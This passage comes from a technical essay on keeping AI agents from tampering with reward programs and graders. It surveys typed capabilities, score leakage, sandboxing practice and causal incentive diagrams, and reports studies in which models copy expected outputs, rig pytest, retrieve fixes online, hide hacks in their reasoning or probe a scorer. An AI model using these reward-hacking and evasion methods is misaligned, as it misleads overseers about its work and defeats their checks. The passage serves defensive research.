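In words, if everything the code starts with can have only acceptable effects, then the whole code can have only acceptable effects. The proof shows that each way of building a larger expression from smaller ones preserves this property. If $\rho$ contains no capabilities and the acceptable effect is printing nothing, the theorem implies that code without `out` never prints.

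This property, effect parametricity, is more useful once programs can define their own capabilities. In a slightly richer language, Devriese and colleagues define a capability that prints only upper-case text. The theorem then guarantees that untrusted code holding only that capability can print nothing else. A map of permissions alone can't establish this. For a grader, the equivalent might be a log that accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 20.

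Controlling the capabilities of untrusted code cannot enforce every property. It cannot restrict which value the code returns, so one of the theorem's conditions is that the acceptable effects must not depend on that value.

### Tracked capabilities in Scala

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the type system of Scala 3, a language related to Java, to record which capabilities each value can use. A function of type `A -> B` is pure, meaning it has no side effects. A function of type `A ->{f} B` may use the file `f`. The compiler rejects code that passes the second kind of function where the first is required. Agent-written code must also avoid unchecked type casts and reflection, which could hide a capability from the compiler.

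One system restricts AI agents by having them write Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. Secret data comes in a wrapper that only pure functions can process, so a program can summarize a secret document but can't print the summary where the agent would see it or send it over the network. In the main experiment, two models worked on a project containing secrets, with and without the wrapper. Each setting had 120 trials that paired ordinary tasks with planted malicious instructions, plus 11 in which the user asked for the secrets.

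| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. Without the wrapper, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of them and Claude in 2. The completion figures are less informative because, without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user.

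Writing typed programs had little effect on the agents' performance on two benchmarks. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. On a third benchmark, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded, because the agent quoted a public hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. Odersky and colleagues describe task success there as comparable to that of an earlier defence, but the results varied widely. With one model, success on office tasks was 53%, compared with 81% for the earlier defence.

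None of this measures reward programs, but several parts of the design would carry over:

- A training system could accept only rewards with a pure function type. The compiler would then reject a reward that writes a file or updates a running average, and it usually checks a short program in under a second.
- The summarising model in one of their examples has no tools and no memory of earlier requests, as a pure judge would. The types can ensure that the program passes it no capabilities, but whoever runs the model has to ensure that it keeps no history.
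- A programmer can mark a cache as safe after verifying that it stores only earlier results of a function whose output depends on its input alone.

The results also suggest that language models could write rewards under these rules. GPT-4 wrote rewards without such rules in *Eureka*. But the guarantees do not cover timing or external commands, so a grader would still need to run the submission in a sandbox.

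### What the score itself gives away

Even a pure reward program sends the agent information through the number it returns. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can give a program confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Similarly, in grading, the developer gives the grader the hidden answers and wants to keep them from the agent.

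Lampson lists the ways such a program could leak data. It could remember the data and return it when its owner calls, write it to a permanent or temporary file, send it in a message, or signal it by locking and unlocking files or varying the load on the machine. A pure program cannot remember data between calls, write files or send messages, but it can still leak through the machine's load or its own running time. For example, the running time of a grader that stops at the first failed test shows roughly how far the submission got.

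The score corresponds to another item on the list, the bill, which the program's owner has to receive. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's format can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but says eliminating it is much harder. His remedy is to let the customer determine the bill in advance from published prices. Developers can't determine a score in advance because it has to depend on the work.

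He also requires that any untrusted program the confined program calls be confined too. The agent's submission is an untrusted program, and the grader has to give it the test inputs to run it. If the submission can save those inputs where the agent can later read them, they can leak even if the grader itself has no side effects.

A score from 20 tests usually carries less than its maximum of 4.4 bits. If the agent guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions, and each guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, scores near 10 are much more common than scores near 0 or 20. The score then carries about 3.2 bits on average. If the agent already knows that it will get either 19 or 20, the score carries at most 1 bit.

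These small amounts add up when the agent can keep submitting answers to the same questions. It can answer "yes" to all 20 questions, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After the first score and 19 changes, it knows every answer, because it can work out the last one from the first score. No strategy can guarantee finding every answer with fewer than five scores, because four scores have only $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible combinations and there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible answer keys. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses this kind of counting to bound how much an analyst can learn from repeated scores.

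If the grader reports only whether all 20 answers are right, each failure eliminates a single answer key, and the agent needs about 524,000 guesses on average. But the agent then gets no credit for partial success and may have nothing to learn from. Expected outputs in coding tasks are usually much longer than one bit, so recovering them from scores alone would take far more attempts. In training, the agent can recover answers this way without planning to or remembering its earlier attempts.

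Machine learning competitions have the same problem when contestants repeatedly submit predictions for a hidden data set. *The Ladder* (2015) shows that under the usual scoring system, the leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can mean ten times the error. It proposes releasing a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a significant margin. If the best score is 0.60 and the margin is 0.10, a contestant whose next submission scores 0.65 still sees 0.60.

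This solution does not suit training well. The grader would have to store the best earlier score, so it would no longer be pure, and it would not reward the small improvements that the agent learns from. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also finds that the method may be vulnerable to contestants with many accounts, since the amount of hidden data its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Thousands of parallel attempts with separate records would resemble thousands of accounts. Developers can instead replace the hidden tests regularly and keep a second set that never affects the reward. If scores rise on the first set but not on the second, the agent may be learning the answers instead of the task.

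## Keeping the agent away from the reward's code, inputs and answers

An agent that can open the file of expected outputs gets all the hidden answers at once, while recovering them from scores alone takes many attempts. Restricting what the reward program can access doesn't prevent this, so the designer also has to restrict what the agent can reach. Even a pure grader with a short list of inputs gives full marks to a wrong program if the agent has edited one of those inputs or copied the answers. Restricting the agent's reach is more practical for software than for physical sensors, because a grader's files can be on another machine.

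### Four kinds of reach

An agent can get at a software grader in four ways:

- Changing the grader's code: the agent edits the script that runs the tests or computes the score.
- Changing what the grader reads: the agent edits the tests, the expected outputs or the settings for which tests run. If the training software later reads the score from a file, that file belongs here too.
- Influencing the grader's process: the submitted code runs inside the grader and alters what it does.
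- Reading the answers: the agent finds the expected outputs, or a finished solution, and copies them.

File permissions can prevent the agent from changing the grader's code or the files the grader reads, since both require write access. They offer much less protection against influence on the grader's process. When a test framework loads the submission into its own process, the submission runs with the grader's authority, which makes the framework a confused deputy, like the homework grader that imports a student's file.

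An agent that can read the answers can copy them and get full marks without tampering, because the grader is meant to reward output that matches. If the agent can read the grader's code but not the answers, it gains a smaller advantage from seeing what the grader fails to check.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. On a later task that was not used in training, the models rewrote their own reward code in fewer than 1% of trials. Since then, researchers have seen tampering emerge in training without such a series, as when OpenAI's coding agent learned to edit its tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its reward in coding environments could go on to show deception and sabotage-like behaviour in other evaluations.

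### How often agents use the access they have

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) put each of 154 hard programming problems in a folder with a solution template, the test cases and the testing script, and let coding agents read, edit and run every file. They held back up to 10 of each problem's tests without telling the agent. To find hacks, they used the held-back tests, a check for edited test files and language-model judges, and a person reviewed the attempts these flagged.

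Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows the results for three commercial agents.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 sound problems: copied expected outputs into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 145 sound problems: modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
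| 145 sound problems: wrote a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| 9 problems with faulty tests: copied expected outputs into the program | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The agents rarely used their write access. Gemini modified the testing script once, but its solution was also correct under the original script. It also deleted test files in a few attempts, apparently to tidy up after passing. The agents copied answers more often, especially when an honest solution could not pass, though nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

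These low rates are weak evidence of how often models hack during training, because the benchmark did not reinforce hacks. They also come from 2025 models that had ten minutes per problem. Gabor and colleagues tested newer models in a common set-up and found no clear trend over time across developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose, but the problems stayed the same, so the more capable models may hack on harder tasks instead.

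*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides evidence for that from tests of 13 models on multi-step work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The standard set-up imitated common practice by putting the grading script in the agent's workspace and files of information about the task next to the inputs. A separate program outside the sandbox checked whether the work was correct, and a rule-based detector searched the logs for exploits.

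In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the folder, found a file that already contained the identifiers and copied them, using two tool calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it required a trained model but never loaded it. The agent submitted an empty model file with invented results.

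Across all tasks, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differs in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Harder versions of the tasks had the same exploits, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant on its own. A model's good behaviour on easy tasks is therefore a weak reason to leave the answers within its reach.

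Thaman then tried four safeguards, first one at a time and then together.

| Set-up | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| Intermediate outputs that vary at random between tasks | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Information about the task removed from the agent's files | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict parsing | 3.8% |
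| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks completed correctly fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, which is well within the noise. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but there were only 6.5 to remove, so some of the safeguards must have blocked the same exploits.

Part of the improvement follows from how the benchmark counts exploits. It counted opening the file of precomputed answers as an exploit, and that file was removed. This is still a gain, but the models were not being trained in the hardened set-up, so nothing reinforced a search for the remaining weaknesses. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

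### Training against a leaky grader

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of running a submission inside the grader by grading the same programs with two evaluators. The leaky one used pytest, a common Python test framework, which ran the submitted code and loaded any extra files that came with it. A submission could end the test run early with a success signal, return a value that counted as equal to anything, or change how the framework reported failures.

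The strict evaluator ran the solution in an isolated process, called the required function on the same inputs and compared the result with the expected output as text. A run that ended early failed because it returned no value. A solution could not pass by returning a value with a rigged equality test, because the evaluator did not use that test. The evaluator also never loaded the files that could change the reports.

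Let $D(s)$ be the set of known hacking methods that a detector finds in submission $s$, and let each evaluator return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack under this condition:

$$D(s) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ E_{\text{leaky}}(s) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ E_{\text{strict}}(s) = 0$$

The detector alone would not be enough, because suspicious code may never run or may accompany a correct solution. A difference between the evaluators isn't conclusive either, since the strict one might reject a good solution for an unrelated reason, such as its output format.

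They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard competitive programming problems. The reward came from the leaky evaluator and a small formatting component. They used the strict evaluator only to audit the results. In one version, the prompt described the three methods. During training, the pass rate rose under the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero under the strict one. Instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

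In the other version, the prompt did not mention hacking, but the models had already learned about the test environment from synthetic documents. The two pass rates diverged for all four models, and the known methods explained most of the gap. In almost all hacking submissions from two of the models, the reasoning hid or disguised the hack, even though training did not reward concealment.

The difficulty of the problems probably contributed to these results. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail honestly and score 0, while one hacks the evaluator and scores 1. The average is 0.125. The hack is 0.875 above it and each honest attempt is 0.125 below, so training reinforces only the hack. On easier problems, it could reinforce correct solutions too.

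The researchers also made sure the models knew about the methods, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them by itself. But public documentation describes how test frameworks work, and a capable coding model was probably trained on it.

A leaky grader can affect models other than the one it trains. Hu and colleagues gave ten passing programs, which a hacking model had written for other problems, to models that had not been through this training. Confirmed hacks then made up 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and 77% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only 0.4% of GPT-5.5's.

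### Answers in the repository and on the web

A designer can hide the expected outputs and still leave the answer available elsewhere. Many coding tasks come from real bugs that developers have since fixed, so the fix may exist in the project's later history or on its public website. Jain studied this problem for Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing model examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of such tasks. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

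In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the copy of the project's history that came with the task. In one task from a related benchmark, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the machine had a repaired version of the program. It inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Jain reran the benchmark after replacing the project's history with a single starting version and blocking network access except to approved software package sources.

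| Model | Standard access | History and network restricted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest setting) | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models did. Cursor ran this study itself, but its own model had the largest drop on this benchmark.

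If the audit is accurate, successful attempts that retrieved the fix made up about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score ($0.63 \times 87.1$). The score fell by only 14 points without access, so the model could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. In training, retrieval would have earned reward in all of them, including those where the model could have learned from doing the work.

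Blocking access to answers may not account for all the lost points, because the restrictions also prevented the agent from reading documentation or learning from earlier changes to the project, as a human programmer would. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of the task when the aim is to test how well an agent uses the resources of a real project. The designer has to decide whether the score should measure that skill.

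### Safeguards from set-up to score

Three recent documents describe safeguards in current use. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, which a language-model grader marks against hidden criteria. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model. *Isolation Levels*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a guide to the software METR uses to run its tests. The table lists the main measures in the order they take effect.

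| Stage | Safeguard | Reach it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Remove later project history and restrict the network | Reading the answers | The agent loses material it could have used honestly |
| While the agent works | Keep the grader, tests and criteria elsewhere | Changing the grader's code or what it reads, and reading the answers | The agent can't check its work against the final tests |
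| When the agent stops | Stop every process it left running | Changing files during grading | Any server that the agent started has to be started again |
| During grading | Use a fresh environment | Changes to the grader's surroundings | Work that the agent did not submit as files is lost |
| During grading | Run the submission in its own process | Influencing the grader's process | The grader needs a narrow way to pass inputs and receive outputs |
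| When grading ends | Take the score from the grader's own output | Forging the score file | Little beyond some engineering work |

The agents in sudo L7 see no project history beyond the starting version, and they can connect only to the service that runs the model. Reflection also removes later history and any files that could reveal the reference solution. It creates some Beam tasks by deleting a feature from a working project and asking the model to rebuild it. Copies of the deleted code can survive in compiled or generated files, so Reflection rebuilds those files, searches the environment for remaining copies and has adversarial agents try to recover the answer.

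An agent may still be able to reach the web when its sandbox's network connection is blocked. Some model providers offer web search that runs on their own servers, which the sandbox's network rules don't cover. METR advises treating such a tool as network access.

Reflection also tests its graders before training. In its command-line tasks, a script that does nothing must score 0 in all five runs, and a reference solution must score 1 every time. An adversarial agent with a list of known hacks then tries to get full marks for a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discards every task where the agent succeeds.

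METR's guide recommends that, while the agent works, the scorer, the reference solution and the hidden tests stay in a separate container without a network connection. The agent can't reach that container, but the trusted software that runs the evaluation can. In sudo L7, the hidden criteria aren't on the agent's machine until the agent's turn has ended.

Stronger isolation of the agent's container has practical drawbacks. METR's strict setting does not support graphics processors unless the user makes an exception, and the exception removes part of the protection. In a test that started programs one after another, one of the more secure options allowed about 35 starts per second, compared with about 410 on a less restricted network setting. Restrictions can also conflict. If the agent's container can't run anything as the administrator, the evaluation software has to install its own tools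 under the agent's account, where the agent can read them.

Heiner and colleagues grade in the agent's own container after the agent stops. This lets the grader run the agent's work where the agent left it and, in some tasks, open the finished application in a browser. But the agent could have altered the container, so the system has to undo or detect those changes.

The system stops leftover processes before grading, after the automatic tests, and after the grader finishes. Otherwise, a process from the agent's turn could read or change the criteria after they arrive. The system also records the agent's edits without relying on the project's version-control settings, since the agent could have changed them to hide an edit. The grader ignores instruction files left by the agent.

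Reflection avoids most of these problems during grading by applying the agent's submitted changes in a separate environment. Its command-line tasks originally ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, as in Harbor's older format. The report describes this setup as "generally not robust to reward hacking", so Reflection separated the two. It then had to check that its software tasks still worked when only the submission was carried over to the grading environment.

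A submission that the test framework loads can influence the grader's process, even in a separate environment. Reflection partly addresses this in its rebuilt-feature tasks, where the grader rejects unauthorised changes to test selection and to how Python loads code. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator is closer to least authority because it runs the submission in its own process. But it compares results as text, which works best for functions that return simple values and would be harder to use for a website or a database.

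METR warns that if scoring code runs as the administrator and the agent can influence that code, the agent can gain the administrator's remaining powers. Running the submission under an account with fewer powers limits the damage.

When grading ends, the sudo L7 system takes the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a file the agent could modify. It also compares the grader program with its official release and records signs of tampering, such as a score file that existed before grading. These measures protect the score as it leaves the grader, but they can't correct a score that the submission has already influenced from inside the grader.

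In Reflection's software and command-line tasks, a language-model judge also examines submissions that pass the tests, and a submission gets no credit for correctness if the judge finds a hack. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during training as the model discovered new hacks. It also monitors the model's reasoning for signs of hacking but does not directly reward or penalise that reasoning's content.

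A judge of this kind may do better if it can't see the evaluator's result. When Hu and colleagues used separate models to accept or reject submissions, most of the models accepted more hacks if they could see that the submission had passed the leaky evaluator. The models also rejected some genuine solutions, which in training would mean withholding reward from them.

### What isolation leaves open

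Isolating a weak test from the agent does not make the test stronger. In EvilGenie, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three programs that were wrong in general but passed both the visible and the held-out tests, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. The agent had never seen the held-out tests, so hiding them more securely would have changed nothing. Some models that Hu and colleagues trained wrote answers to particular test cases into their programs, and those programs also passed the strict evaluator.

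Tests can also be too strict. The commercial agents in EvilGenie copied answers far more often on the nine problems with faulty tests, where an honest solution might fail. Reflection uses one judge to look for correct solutions that the tests would reject, and another to try to write incomplete solutions that the tests would accept. These checks improve what the grader measures but don't control access.

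An agent can still persuade a language-model grader through the material the grader has to read. In sudo L7, the system marks off the agent's text so that the grader won't mistake it for instructions. This protects the grader from commands, but not from convincing false claims about the work. The grader can test those claims by inspecting and running the code, though this requires more access than reading a report does.

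Hiding the grader can also change how the agent behaves. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found that exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step. In every type of task, this was the first step the grader checked against something the agent couldn't see. He suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. Longer chains are also harder, which could explain part of the increase, but rates levelled off or fell slightly after the fifth step.

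An agent that can't see how it will be scored may also try to find out. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A secret scorer therefore needs protection from deliberate searching as well as accidental discovery. METR warns in its guide that "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." For high-risk runs, it recommends that people also review the agent's actions as they happen and end the run if the agent goes beyond its task.

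## Where causal influence diagrams place the incentive to tamper

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but not whether it would earn more reward by reaching further. A designer can study that incentive before training with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what can affect what. The designer can sometimes prove from the arrows alone that the agent has nothing to gain from influencing a particular variable, such as the reward program's settings.

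### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Diamond utility nodes represent the numbers the agent tries to increase, here its observed rewards. Circular chance nodes represent everything else, random or not. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires the graph to be acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A variable that changes over time, such as a file, therefore gets a new node at each step.

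An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at the arrow's tail can causally influence that node. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it decides.

The grader with 20 tests makes a small example. Let $A$ be the agent's decision about what program to write, $F$ the solution file, $K$ the expected outputs and $R$ the score. If the agent can't reach the expected outputs, the diagram is

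$$A \to F \to R \leftarrow K$$

There is no information link from $K$ to $A$, because the agent can't see the expected outputs.

The diagram contains no numbers. A full model adds the probabilities of each chance and utility node's values, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node has no probabilities until the agent chooses a policy, which can depend only on the nodes with information links to that decision. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

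The arrows must represent causation, not just statistical association. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a pavement that gets slippery when it rains or a sprinkler is on. A diagram with the arrows reversed can fit the same statistics, but it would imply that making the pavement slippery causes rain. Similarly, good programs and high scores usually occur together, but overwriting the score doesn't improve the program.

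### The directed-path rule

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. In the diagram, both effects have to travel along arrows. Influencing a variable $X$ can therefore be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a path on which every arrow points the same way:

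$$A \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to R$$

In the small example, the solution file is on such a path. The expected outputs $K$ have an arrow into the score $R$ but no path from the agent's decision $A$, so changing them can't be an instrumental goal. If the agent could write to the file that holds the expected outputs, the diagram would have an arrow $A \to K$, which completes the path $A \to K \to R$.

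An earlier version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only a path from a variable to the reward for there to be an incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this overstates an agent's incentives because it includes events the agent can't bring about. In *Agent Incentives*, a variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from setting it, and it has an instrumental control incentive if the agent can also benefit by influencing it through its decision. Protecting the expected outputs removes the instrumental control incentive but not the value of control, since an agent that could set them would still gain.

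The formal definition compares two hypothetical outcomes. Let $D$ be the decision and $U$ the total reward. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ for the total reward if $X$ took that value but the agent's actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

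where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. The paper's example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Here $X$ is the user's opinions, and $U_{X_d}$ is the number of clicks on the posts actually shown, from a user whose opinions other posts had shaped. If that number differs from the ordinary number of clicks, the effect on opinions matters to the reward separately from the appeal of the posts.

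*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision $D$ admits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a reward. "Admits" means that some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. The path is necessary because without a path from $D$ to $X$, a different decision would leave $X$ unchanged, and without a path from $X$ to a reward, a different $X$ would leave the reward unchanged. In either case, the two expectations are equal. The paper also shows how to construct probabilities that produce the incentive whenever the path exists, so no rule based on the diagram alone can be stricter.

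The theorem covers a single decision, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that this line of work had not yet been extended to several agents or several decisions. A designer can partly get around this limit by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The argument that rules out incentives also holds for any number of steps, since a decision can't affect a variable at any step if no path of arrows leads from the decision to that variable.

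### Why a diagram can only rule goals out

A path shows only that a goal is possible. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $Y$ may depend on $X$, but the actual probabilities of $Y$ may not vary with $X$. Suppose a designer draws an arrow from a configuration file to the score because the grader loads the file. If the file only sets the colour of the test report, the agent gains nothing by editing it. *Agent Incentives* adds that the diagrams don't help to compare the strength of two incentives.

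An agent with no goal of changing a variable may still change it as a side effect. An agent that clears disk space to run its program may delete somebody's notes, even if the notes have no effect on its reward.

In the paper that introduced the rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues show that if every path from an observation $O$ to the reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal in influencing $O$ is to make it more informative. For example, an agent that runs its own tests and is the only reader of the log gains from making the log more detailed, but gains nothing from falsifying it.

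The same pattern describes an agent that looks for hidden answers:

$$A_1 \to O \to A_2 \to R, \qquad K \to O, \qquad K \to R$$

The first action, $A_1$, is opening a folder. What the agent sees there, $O$, may depend on the expected outputs, $K$, and the agent then writes its program, $A_2$. The agent has a possible instrumental goal to make $O$ informative about $K$, but this isn't tampering because it never changes $K$. *Agent Incentives* calls the benefit of seeing $K$ value of information, which a variable has if letting the agent observe it before deciding would raise the best attainable reward. If the agent can honestly pass 17 of the 20 tests but could pass all of them after seeing the expected outputs, their value of information is $1 - 0.85 = 0.15$.

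A chain of thought that no grader reads also affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only instrumental goal for that reasoning is to make it more useful to the agent. But the diagram covers a single attempt, so it omits the pressure that training on outputs can put on the reasoning, as in the experiments with Qwen3-4B.

### Rocks and diamonds with a changeable reward

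To model reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the agent alter the reward in their grid. Two parameters set what each kind of object is worth:

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\#\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter has its own tile and switches between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent steps on that tile. The user also has a tile, and when the agent visits it, the parameters take their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. These values are reversed at the start, so the agent loses reward for diamonds and earns it for rocks.

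The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving objects, assuming the goal area has room for all three.

| What the agent does | $\Theta^R_{\text{diamond}}$ | $\Theta^R_{\text{rock}}$ | Goal area contains | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and gathers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
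| Avoids the user and gathers rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, steps once on the diamond parameter and gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

The agent's observed reward is lowest when it does what the designer wants. The last column serves as a performance function, the term *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses for a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures whether it behaved as intended.

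The diagram for this grid has two routes from the first action to the rewards. In the intended one, the agent moves objects, which changes the state $S$:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The tampering route goes through the reward parameters instead:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to \Theta^R_3 \to R_3$$

In the model, the next parameters can also depend on the current state, which includes the agent's position. This creates a slower tampering route, $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta^R_3 \to R_3$, in which the agent first walks towards a parameter tile.

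Whether tampering earns the agent more reward depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Suppose an agent that keeps the initial parameters has both rocks in place with $n$ steps left. Changing the diamond parameter and fetching the diamond takes $k$ extra steps, and neither plan earns anything until all its objects are in place. Keeping the parameters earns $2n$ and changing one earns $3(n-k)$, so the change earns more only if $n > 3k$. With five extra steps, $n$ must be greater than 15. If the reward program already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to change it, although the diagram still contains the path.

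In an earlier version of the grid, the agent could change the rules by pushing words, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to tamper there. This confirms the incentive in one small world where tampering took a few moves, but it is little evidence of how easily an agent would find a harder way to tamper.

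Avoiding the user counts as tampering in this model, even though the agent edits nothing. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering by the conditions under which the user expects the reward program to become correct. In the grid, those conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on a parameter tile. If the designer fences off both parameter tiles, the agent can still earn 2 per step instead of 1 by avoiding the user's correction. The arrow from action to parameters remains, because the agent's route still determines whether the parameters change. To remove the arrow, the correction would have to happen whatever the agent does, for example at a fixed step.

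The definition also depends on which part of the world the designer calls the reward program. If the designer treated the two parameter tiles as ordinary features of the grid, the same behaviour would be a correct solution to the game.

### Fake diamonds in the camera

In reward-input tampering, the reward program stays the same but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues model this with another grid, in which the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of itself. The reward program uses the same view and rewards the agent for the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles. The fakes keep their positions in the agent's view as it moves, until it tries to add a fifth, which clears them all.

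This grid has one real diamond, so an honest agent can earn 1 per step. An agent that leaves the real diamond where it is, collects four fakes and then looks at the goal area can earn up to 4 per step if all four visible tiles lie in that area.

The observation $O_t$ depends on the state and on a second set of parameters, $\Theta^O_t$, which describe how the things that matter for the task appear in the observation. The intended and tampering paths are

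$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Some influence on $\Theta^O$ is harmless. For example, an agent changes what its camera shows when it turns its head. Tampering means pushing the relationship between state and observation outside the range the designer intended.

When the agent flipped the Lego brick, the reward program received the correct height of the bottom face, so this wasn't reward-input tampering. The agent influenced the reward along the intended path, through $S$, by reaching a real state that the reward program scored too highly. The diagram has the same arrows for flipping the brick as for stacking it, so it offers no protection against a badly chosen reward.

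Sharing a camera with the reward program discourages the agent from tampering somewhat, because the agent needs accurate observations to choose its later actions and four fake diamonds block its own view. If the reward program has a separate camera, the agent can fool the program and still see clearly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this makes the net incentive to tamper stronger. Least authority tends to favour separate inputs, so a designer who separates them should also put the reward program's camera out of the agent's reach.

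### Access rules as missing arrows

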